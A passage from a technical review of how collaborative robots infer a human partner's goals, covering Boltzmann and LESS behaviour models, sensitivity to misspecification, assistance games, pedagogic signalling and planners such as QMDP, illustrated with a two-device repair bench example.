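where *s* measures how similar two paths are in their features and falls off smoothly as they become less alike. (The parameter β is absorbed into the reward here.) Three identical paths then share the weight of one, and both beliefs at the bench return to 0.88. The correction matters most for robot arms, since an arm can make infinitely many slightly different movements, with more of them in open space than in a narrow gap.

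The researchers tested the model on 80 people recruited online, each of whom chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, or about 15 people out of 37, compared with the eight or nine the Boltzmann model predicted. The difference from LESS's prediction was small enough to be due to chance. The study was small and the choice very simple, but the Boltzmann model's error was large and in the expected direction.

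Evidence that the correction improves inference on a real robot is mixed. The robot cannot consider every possible arm movement, so it uses a random sample, and its conclusion depends on which movements are in the sample. With one person's demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model for samples of up to 100 movements, and neither model had an advantage with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled demonstrations from twelve people, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They could not check which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the people's exact preferences. The correction also needs a measure of similarity, which a designer can get wrong. The uncorrected formula remains common, and Lu and colleagues use it in their 2026 work on walking people.

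A related error is to assume the person has options that they don't. If a cable blocks the way to the right-hand device, a step left is no evidence of the person's goal, but a robot that hasn't noticed the cable raises its belief that the goal is the left-hand device to 0.88. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### When the errors all point the same way

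Habits and biases do not cancel out the way random slips do, so it matters how wrong the behaviour model can be before the robot infers the wrong goal.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann person with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks only four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. The robot that assumes a Boltzmann person concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better.

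*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the behaviour model can make the robot badly wrong about the person's goal. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observed actions and any assumed behaviour model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the robot's squared error in inferring that person's reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny interval around each observed action. A tall, narrow spike in probability there hardly changes the overall distribution, but all the actions the robot has seen lie inside the spikes.

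Nobody's biases are likely to be arranged so unluckily, and the researchers also proved a milder result. It needs the probability of each action to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as a parameter increases, it doesn't become more attractive again later. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

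The left side of the inequality is the average squared difference between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side depends on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, measured in the states the person visits. The constant *c* is larger when the probabilities change more sharply with the parameters. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the inferred goal.

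Simulations with short-sighted and overconfident people followed this pattern, and so did a test with real players. Ten people played a game of steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the robot had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the robot's behaviour model step by step from near-perfect play toward that policy. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, with no sudden failures. But the robot had to infer only one number, and the "real" person was an average of ten people.

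Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that the numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its numbers greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same, while changing the reward for repairing the left device first from 0.01 to −0.01 barely changes the numbers but reverses which choice is better. Using a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also call the log-concavity condition opaque, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task that violates it.

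These results are easier to reconcile at the bench, where the robot only has to choose between two goals. If it assumes β = 2 when the true value is 0.5, it becomes confident too early but still identifies the correct goal after enough steps, because the long-run result depends only on which way the person steps more often. Suppose someone wants the device on the right but has a habit of stepping left. The robot eventually becomes certain of the correct goal if they step right 55% of the time, but of the wrong goal if they step right 45% of the time. Most errors in the behaviour model therefore make little difference, but a small error can reverse the result when the person steps right close to 50% of the time.

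The landing game suggests that ordinary biases do little harm in a simple task, but it doesn't support broader conclusions. If a person is known to have a strong habit, the robot's model of their behaviour should include it. If no such habit is known, the robot should still allow for the possibility that its confident estimates are wrong.

### When the person changes their mind

A person can also change goals partway through a task. Shifting a little probability between goals before each observation, as in the last section, works well for walking, where the last few steps are usually the best guide to where someone is going. In a longer task, earlier actions may still be evidence about the new goal. If a cook switches from a salad to a stew, for example, the vegetables already chopped may be useful for both. A robot that forgets the chopping loses useful evidence, but one that remembers every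 action also keeps evidence that applies only to the salad.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, November 2025) describes a method for this problem. The robot has a list of recipes and many possible orders of steps for each. It keeps up to three selections of the person's past actions, each a guess at which ones still matter, and adds every new action to all of them. The robot assumes that the goal has not changed until none of the selections fits any recipe, and then it infers a switch.

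The robot then drops actions from the history, starting with the least general one, meaning the one that occurs in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the newest one all fit a single recipe. If someone has fetched yogurt and berries, started the blender and then poured the yogurt into a glass, starting the blender is a good candidate to drop. Finally, the robot chooses a next step for itself that is useful for many of the remaining recipes, which also leaves the person with steps that reveal more about their goal.

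The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, three times each, with three kinds of cook. One never changed recipe, another changed once and made no mistakes, and a third changed once and made a mistake in one step out of ten. They mainly compared the new method with a Bayesian filter that allows for switches but relies on the most recent actions. For cooks who kept to one recipe, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through. For cooks who switched, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps, even when the cook made mistakes. The mistakes matter because they can also produce a sequence that fits no recipe, and so look like a switch.

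The new method differs from the filter in both how it treats the past and how it chooses the robot's actions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference contributes. There is very little evidence from people. One of the researchers cooked with a physical robot, starting on a berry smoothie and changing to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the filter didn't detect it until the final step. The new method requires a complete list of recipes, strict turn-taking and no repeated actions. The simulated cooks changed recipes at most once.

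### When nobody can list the goals

In December 2025 the same group introduced BALI, a method that doesn't need a list of goals in advance (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*). The robot starts with a loose request such as "I want something sweet and healthy" and then watches what the person does. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the request and the actions so far. It repeats this after every action, so it can add new dishes and drop unlikely ones. The language model also scores possible next steps by how well they suit the candidate dishes and the request. The robot looks a few steps ahead and takes the first step of the best sequence. If it is too uncertain, it can ask a question.

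The team ran 967 simulated meals. Each combined two preferences with one of 30 recipes, none of which the robot had on a list. A recipe took 23 steps on average. One of the methods used for comparison was GOOD, published by Ma and colleagues in 2024, which infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone.

| Method | First guess correct | True dish among top three | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
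| Small language model, no planning | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| Large language model, no planning | 45% | 75% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only (GOOD) | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

When the robot asked no questions, BALI's first guess was right barely more often than GOOD's, but the robot wasted about a third as many steps with BALI. This is probably because BALI nearly always had the true dish among its top three guesses and chose actions that suited several candidates, so its first guess didn't have to be right. Asking questions, about two per meal, did more to improve the first guess.

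A correct list of goals still helps. Without questions, the number of extra steps fell from 4.9 to 1.9 when the researchers gave BALI the 30 recipes, and to 0.12 when they also gave it many ways of making each dish. If a workshop repairs only two devices, it therefore makes sense to give the robot that list.

The test was also easier than an open-ended kitchen would be, because it used smoothies, stews and salads, which any language model can name. A repair done in only one workshop would be harder to guess. Three members of the research group who had not worked on the method tried it with a real arm. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step, and in one trial it started blending before all the ingredients were there. Ghose and colleagues also assumed that the cook keeps the same goal throughout and, in simulation, makes no mistakes. Their method for changing goals also handles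 mistakes, but it needs a complete list of recipes.

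## Whether the person is taking the robot into account

So far the robot has mostly assumed that the person acts as if alone. But at the bench, the person knows the robot is there and needs its help with every repair. They might follow it, wait for it, keep out of its way, or step left mainly to show it where to go. The same step is different evidence in each case, so the robot needs an assumption about whether the person is taking it into account.

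### Three assumptions

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, distinguish three kinds of model. With a *first-order* model, the robot represents the person's goals and beliefs to predict their actions. With a *second-order* model, it also represents what the person believes about the robot. With a *shared* model, the person and robot have the same expectations about how the team will do the job. You et al. define the first-order case more strictly, as one in which the person acts independently, without considering what the robot might do.

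That strict version fails in the bench example because a repair needs both the person and the robot. Someone who plans as if the robot did not exist has no reason to walk to either device, so a step left would not be evidence of a preference. Designers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the person heads for the preferred device. But suppose the robot is already standing on the left, and a person who would rather start on the right goes left to get its help. A first-order robot still counts each step as evidence for "left first", mistaking the effect of its own position for the person's preference.

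A second-order robot can avoid this mistake by considering whether the person would have gone left if the robot had been elsewhere. But it has to guess what the person thinks the robot will do, and the person may be wrong about that. Someone who assumes the robot already knows their plan won't signal it, and a robot that expects signals will misread their behaviour. The model is also circular, because the person's behaviour depends on the robot policy that the planner is still trying to find. You et al. avoid this circularity by first computing what the person would do if they could also control the robot.

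A shared model can be very efficient. The person and robot might agree that the person waits one step if they want the device on the right and moves at once if they want the one on the left. If the person then pauses to look for a screwdriver, the robot treats the pause as proof that they want the device on the right and goes there. You et al. tested a robot that followed its half of a jointly computed plan. The simulated people it worked with behaved rather erratically and had not agreed to follow the other half, and the robot never finished the repairs.

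There is some evidence that people's movements depend on what they expect a robot to do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of two people walking past a robot arm that is packing a box. One is confident that the arm will stay near the box and passes close to it. The other thinks it may swing round and gives it a wide berth. Both want to get to the same place, so a robot that ignores their expectations could misread the detour as a different goal. Brooks and Szafir add the person's expectation *m* to the list of hidden quantities and infer it together with the goal from the observed path ξ:

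$$P(m,\theta \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid m,\theta)\,P(m,\theta).$$

The Boltzmann formula again gives the probability of the path, with action values that depend on how the person thinks the robot will move. Summing over *m* gives the belief in each goal.

Brooks and Szafir collected data from 102 people who steered a dot across an online grid, past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased them. Players knew which kind of robot they faced, so the researchers could compare the expectation they inferred from each player's moves with the player's real one. The moves revealed something about the players' expectations, though Brooks and Szafir warn that the inference may be noisy. They keep the recursion short by treating each expected robot as a simple rule for moving, and they assume that the person's expectation stays the same throughout the encounter.

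### The assistance game

Tabrez and colleagues class the assistance game as a shared model, because its solution is a pair of policies that fit each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

Here *S* is the set of states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the next state is *s′*. Θ is the set of possible objectives, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive. Both players know $P_0$, the probability of each combination of starting state and objective. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

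Only the person observes θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

At the bench, Θ contains "left first" and "right first", $P_0$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and *R* is the list of points from the first section.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In their example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so someone working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5, about 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the person instead makes one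 of each, they lose 0.02 on their own work, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

Inverse reinforcement learning would therefore count the person's best first move as a mistake, because it assumes they are simply doing the task well. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot learned more from routes designed to teach than from routes that only collected reward. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately imperfect person. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same route, so the person could not show which one was theirs.

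### Solving the game as a POMDP

Problems in which two players act on different information are usually much harder than POMDPs, but in the assistance game θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. A coordinator who sees everything except θ could therefore direct both players. At each step, the coordinator would choose the robot's action and give the person a rule, such as "step left if you want the left device first, otherwise step right". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states, and that for every pair of policies in the game there is a coordinator's policy that earns the same reward. It also follows that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

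The difficulty is the number of rules, because each one names an action for every possible goal. The coordinator has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

choices at each step. With the seven actions that You and colleagues give each player, that is 343 choices for two goals and about two billion for ten.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid trying every rule. (A Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow.) A candidate plan for the robot already specifies its response to each thing the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the planner can use that plan to compute how good each action is for them. Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action $a^R$ now and follows plan $v(a^H)$ once it has seen the person's action.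 With θ included in the state *s*, the value of the person's action and the value of the whole plan are

$$Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s'),$$

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H\big)\, Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma).$$

The planner now chooses only among the robot's own seven actions, however many goals there are. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can be any rule based on the action values, such as always choosing the best action, as in the original game, or following the Boltzmann formula.

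In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the old update took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the old method had not finished after two hours, and the new one needed five seconds. These are still small problems, and the new update doesn't remove the general difficulty of solving POMDPs.

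### What teaching looks like

Malik and colleagues used the faster method to study how the person and robot play larger games. In one, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, both of which need meat and bread. A person who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, even though making bread would bring the meal closer. The robot infers that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes.

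Researchers call a person who acts this way *pedagogic* and a robot that interprets actions as teaching *pragmatic*. A *literal* robot assumes that the person is acting as if alone. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, 2017) had earlier combined the assistance game with the Boltzmann model. The value of each of the person's actions includes its effect on the robot's belief, which in turn depends on how the robot expects the person to choose. The planner therefore looks for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues compared the two kinds of team on a simulated meal with four recipes.

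| Simulated cook | Correct meal, literal robot and cook who ignores it | Correct meal, pragmatic robot and cook who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps a great deal unless the cook is very erratic. But in every row the simulated cook behaves exactly as the robot assumes, so the table doesn't show how well a robot would do with a real cook.

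Even partners who want to cooperate may settle on different signals. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a blue button and a red button who wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. The obvious code is to press the blue button for the blue object, but pressing it for the red object works equally well if both partners expect it. Both codes satisfy the equations, though people tend to settle on the obvious one.

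You et al. reject two assumptions of the assistance game. The first is that the person will follow the policy computed for them, which Hadfield-Menell et al. themselves call infeasible outside the model. The version with Boltzmann choices allows for mistakes, but the person must still base their choices on the robot's actual plan. The second is that both players can see everything except the goal. In You et al.'s repair task, the person notices the robot only when both are in the same grid cell, and neither can check a device without going to it.

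### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

The block-building robot that Lazarski and Fisac called incorrigible in July 2026 was a literal robot, even though a literal robot looks like the cautious choice when people might not teach. A small change to the bench job gives the same game and shows where the limit comes from. Two spare parts remain, and the person carries one to a device before the robot carries the other. Either the left device needs both parts (goal A) or each device needs one (goal B). Each correctly placed part earns 1 point and each misplaced part loses 1.

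Suppose the person carries a part left. Under goal A this is the only good move, so someone who acts as if alone makes it with probability 1. Under goal B, left and right are equally good, so the probability is 0.5. If *b* is the robot's initial belief in goal A, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times 0.5} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The robot's belief that the person wants goal A rises from 0.25 to only 0.40. Goal B is still more probable under that belief, so the robot carries its own part right, which is wrong if the person wants A. Carrying the first part right doesn't help, because the robot would then go left.

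The threshold of two-thirds belief in the wrong goal follows from this formula, since 2*b*/(1 + *b*) reaches one-half when *b* is one-third. Assuming a more careful person doesn't raise the ceiling, because the formula already assumes a perfect one. In general, if a move is one of *k* best moves for goal A and one of *m* for goal B, the ceiling is *mb*/(*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)).

### How four levels of reasoning remove the ceiling

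Lazarski and Fisac's robot works through a short chain of imagined players:

1. H0 is a person who acts as if alone.
2. R1 is a literal robot. It assumes that the person is H0 and usually, though not always, picks the action it thinks best.
3. H2 is a person who knows they are working with R1 and chooses with its response in mind.
4. R3 is the robot that actually acts. It assumes that the person is H2.

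Suppose R1 starts with a belief of 0.25 in goal A and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If the person carries a part left, R1's belief in A becomes 0.40. The expected score is then 0.8 points for going left and 1.2 for going right, so R1 goes left with probability 0.40. If the person carries a part right, R1's belief in goal B becomes 1. The expected score is then 2 points for going left and 0 for going right, and R1 mistakenly goes right with probability only 0.12. H2 can use these probabilities to work out the average score for each move.

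| What the person wants | Average score after carrying left | Average score after carrying right |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A: both parts to the left | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Goal B: one part to each device | 1.20 | 1.76 |

For a person acting alone with goal B, the two moves are equally good. When H2 has goal B, it prefers to carry right because that removes R1's uncertainty about the goal, so carrying left is evidence for goal A. If R3 assumes that H2 never makes a mistake, a single move to the left raises its belief in A from 0.25 to 1. The belief rises to 0.86 if R3 assumes that H2 has β = 5, and to 0.55 if it assumes β = 2, which is still enough for the robot to go left.

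The method depends on R1 sometimes failing to choose its best action. If R1 always chose it, a person with goal A would score zero whichever way they went and have no reason to prefer left. The same problem begins to appear when R1 is very reliable. With β = 10 for R1, H2's two options differ by only 0.04 points under either goal, and for a person with β = 2 the robot's belief rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. The designer chooses R1's β, and Lazarski and Fisac use 1 for most of their plots, but a real person would have to find the same signal without knowing that value.

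Their theorem gives the conditions under which this short chain of reasoning is enough. Every goal must have a best teaching move, and no two goals may share one. After that move, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such a game *action-separable*. If the person and robot both choose perfectly, the policies of H2 and R3 are then an optimal solution to the whole game. This is because the robot learns the goal in one step and the pair earns what a fully informed pair would earn, which no other policies could exceed.

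The two-part job meets both conditions, since going left for A and right for B each allow the full 2 points. The original walk to the toolbox does not, because a detour to signal the repair order would lose 2 points for every extra action. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks the conditions before it returns an answer, and the check takes little computation. They tested it on a simulated block-building task with two target shapes and no human participants. They left out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others.

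### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can draw the wrong conclusion from someone who isn't trying to tell it anything. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake costs at least as much as the opposite one. Write *U* for the reward the team earns, with subscripts *L* for a literal robot or a person who ignores it, and *T* for a robot that expects teaching or a person who teaches. Then

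$$U(H_T,R_T) \ge U(H_T,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_T).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_T$ is the best response to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching a literal robot is, by definition, at least as good as ignoring it. The third holds because $R_L$ is the best response to a person who ignores the robot. The proof applies to any game in which both players share a reward.

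The two-part job shows the size of the effect. Suppose a quarter of people want both parts on the left, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The average scores are then as follows.

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The 1.25 comes from people with goal B who happen to carry their part left. The pragmatic robot takes this as a signal for A and puts the second part in the wrong place. It still does better overall if more than a third of people teach. Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness in their cooking simulations. The pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught. When the person did not teach, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was otherwise rational and 40% if not.

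Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costing points. One group only had to score well. The other group also earned a bonus based on how well a learner did after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

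Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so. The teaching model fitted only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by only ten percentage points, too little to account for the result. Giving the robot a blend of the two models didn't help, although the blend predicted people's moves much better. A model can become better at predicting people's moves but worse at distinguishing the goals behind them, which is what the robot needs it to do.

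Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control, even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. The two-part job supports this, since someone who wants both parts on the left cannot get them there with a literal robot, while anyone who knows the signals can get either result with a pragmatic one. But Lazarski and Fisac did not test their method on Milli and Dragan's data or with new participants, so this doesn't answer the finding about accuracy. A pragmatic robot probably makes more sense for a regular colleague, who can learn from one misplaced part how to carry the next, than for a visitor who will use the robot once.

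### Helping the person to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume more about the teacher. One obstacle is that people misjudge what a learner has understood. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a virtual learner that tracks what its teacher probably thinks it knows. The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a rule the learner has to work out, such as red in one and blue in the other. People tend to keep showing red and blue cards, because these resemble the rule, and neglect the cards that would eliminate shape or number. When the learner detects this habit, it tells the teacher which rule they seem to be teaching and which other rule is still possible.

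Thirty people taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners could also make two statements at a time, so that the new one would not have an advantage merely from giving more feedback. Teachers chose more informative cards after the new learner's two-part feedback than after either simpler learner's. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for both of the others. The evidence that they finished in fewer cards was weak, and they were no more confident about what the learner had learned. The task was so simple that many participants could not tell the learners apart.

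### Planning around what the person can see

A person can also misjudge the robot because they haven't seen what it did. If the robot goes to the left device while someone is facing away, that person may walk to the right only because they don't know the robot is on the left to help. A robot that assumes the person can see everything would treat that movement as evidence of their goal.

Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, give the robot a separate record of what the person knows. In their simulated kitchen, the person sees a 120-degree arc and registers an object only after it has been in view for three time steps. Once it leaves their view, they assume it hasn't changed. The robot uses this record to predict which job the person will do next. For example, someone who hasn't seen the robot pick up an onion may go to fetch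 one.

The planner treats the person's next job as the hidden part of a POMDP. It searches short random sequences of moves for ones that would change what the person knows. It then estimates how each change would affect the rest of the meal, using a simplified version of the task in which the person sees everything. The robot sometimes walks beside the person long enough for them to notice what it is carrying, or waits to pick up a plate until they can see it do so. This lets it inform them without interrupting them, while it gets on with its own work.

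In simulations with six kitchen layouts, the team needed 152 actions on average, compared with 165 when the robot assumed the person could see everything. Hsu and colleagues then tested two layouts with 27 people, blacking out the parts of the screen that the player's character could not see. In one kitchen, people working with the new robot understood the state of the kitchen more accurately (p = 0.015) and interrupted their own jobs less often (p = 0.012). In the other, which had a central island, there was no clear difference, probably because the whole room came into view whenever someone delivered a dish.

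The benefit therefore depends on the layout, and some participants found the robot's detours confusing. The study also made people easier to predict than usual, because players chose a job and the computer then walked their character there by the shortest route. The modelled person takes the next useful job without considering why the robot is making a detour. If a real colleague does consider this, they may think the robot is asking for help or is lost.

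## Planning against many possible goals and ways of behaving

A robot with a belief about the person's goal still has to choose an action. Suppose the robot at the bench can make one trip to the stores before the repairs start. If it fetches a part that fits only the left-hand device, it earns 10 points if the person wants that device first and loses 15 if not, because the part is then in the way and has to go back. The scores are reversed for a part that fits only the right-hand device. The robot can also fetch a tool that both repairs need, which earns 4 points either way.

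If the robot's belief in "left first" is *b*, fetching the left part earns on average

$$10b - 15(1-b) = 25b - 15,$$

which is more than 4 only if *b* is above 0.76. Earlier, two robots saw the same person step left, right and left. The robot that assumed β = 2 ended with a belief of 0.88, so the left part is worth 7 points to it and it fetches the part. The robot that inferred β ended with 0.70, so the part is worth only 2.5 and it fetches the tool. Their assumptions about how carefully the person acts are the only reason they do different things.

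The threshold depends on the stakes. If a correct guess earns *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and the safe choice earns *s*, the robot should commit to the guess when its belief in it is above (*s* + *l*)/(*g* + *l*). If fetching the wrong part lost only 5 points, the threshold would fall to 0.6 and both robots would fetch the left part.

### Three planners

The simplest planner is *predict-then-act*, which picks the most likely goal and plans as if it were certain. At a belief of 0.70, it fetches the left part and gives up 1.5 points on average. Designers often make the robot wait until its belief passes a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, both robots at the bench would stand still, even though the tool is useful whatever the person wants.

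*Hindsight optimisation*, also called QMDP, works out how good each action would be under each goal and averages the results:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q(s,a;\theta).$$

The action value *Q* is calculated on the assumption that the robot will know the goal from the next step onward. The method takes little computation because the robot solves one ordinary planning problem per goal and never has to plan for being unsure later. The trip to the stores involves only one decision, so the assumption doesn't affect the result. The robot gets the averages worked out above and fetches the tool at 0.70.

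A full POMDP planner also calculates how the robot's belief will change, and therefore the value of learning more before choosing. The difference shows when the robot can watch the person for another step before it leaves, which loses 3 points, as in the first section. At a belief of 0.70, the hindsight planner assumes the goal will be known after that step, so it values watching at 10 − 3 = 7 points and chooses it over the tool.

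In fact, the robot learns much less from one more step. The person steps left with probability 0.61, which raises the belief to 0.83 and makes the left part worth 5.8 points. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.50 and the tool, at 4 points, is the best choice. The average is 5.1 points, or 2.1 after subtracting the 3-point penalty for the step. The full planner therefore fetches the tool at once, and would watch only if the penalty were less than about 1.1 points. The hindsight planner would keep watching until its belief in one of the goals passed 0.88.

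Hindsight optimisation can also err in the other direction. It never selects an otherwise worse action to learn more about the goal, because it assumes the robot will learn the goal whatever it does.

### Hindsight optimisation beside a person

Hindsight optimisation had been used in teleoperation, where a robot helps a person steer its arm with a joystick. In 2016, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues adapted it to shared workspaces, where the robot has its own task, in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*. The person tied a ribbon round each of four boxes in a row between them and the robot, and the robot stamped each box, so it needed to reach for one that the person was not about to use.

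The robot tracked the person's hand and gave more probability to the boxes that the hand was approaching efficiently. For each box the person might want, it calculated the cost of reaching the nearest other box. It then moved in the direction with the lowest average cost, and recalculated as the hand moved. The robot did not try to gather information, but the researchers argued that this did not matter here because they assumed that people move in the same way whatever the robot does.

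Each of the 28 participants also worked with two simpler robots. One stamped the boxes in a random order. The other, which used predict-then-act, waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then chose a different box and stopped watching the person until it had finished stamping. After two exclusions, the results were as follows.

| | Random order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
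|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Time the robot took | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

Participants also spent less time idle with hindsight optimisation than with the random order (0.5 seconds against 1.6), but they did not rate it any higher. Collisions lowered ratings, and after the researchers controlled for them, the choice of planner made no significant difference. The comparison was a little unfair to predict-then-act, since a robot that kept checking its prediction on the way to a box could have avoided some of the collisions. The study therefore supports continual replanning at least as much as it supports averaging over goals.

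*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) searches simulated arrangements of objects for ones in which the same planner does badly, using a neural network to predict which will cause long delays. In one case, the robot has just finished with one of three packages and still has to stamp packages 1 and 2, of which package 2 is nearer. Package 2 is the robot's best target unless the person is heading there. The robot calculates that the person is probably heading elsewhere and sets off for package 2, but the person is going there too. By the time the robot has updated its belief, it has to go all the way back to package 1.

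The researchers reproduced this failure on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. They describe such failures as rare, but this one shows the risk of assuming that the goal will be known after one step. A planner that assumed the uncertainty would last longer would have allowed for a longer trip back.

Lazarski and Fisac describe their block-building method as a two-player version of QMDP, which plans one step under uncertainty and values everything after it as if both players knew the goal. This value is exact in their action-separable games, because one well-chosen move by the person identifies the goal. The computation grows in proportion to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions. With ten goals and seven actions per player, the method needs about 490 evaluations, while the coordinator in the original assistance game had about two billion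 choices at each step. The method does not yet cover moves that fit several goals and so only rule out the others.

### Building a model of a person who makes mistakes

The person in the wrapping task could finish their own job alone, but the repairs at the bench need both partners, so the robot has to plan around someone whose behaviour depends on the robot's. You et al. treat this as a full POMDP. Most of their method is for building the model of the person, which they do from a description of the task, without recordings of people.

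For each objective, they first imagine that the person controls both agents and sees everything that either of them sees. That turns the task into a problem with one decision-maker, which standard software can solve. The solution gives a value $Q^*$ for each pair of actions, one by the person and one by the robot. The researchers then make the choice of actions noisy with the Boltzmann formula and add up the probabilities over the robot's actions:

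$$P(a_H \mid b_H) = \sum_{a_R} \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(b_H,a_H,a_R)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'_H,\,a'_R} \exp\big(Q^*(b_H,a'_H,a'_R)/T\big)}.$$

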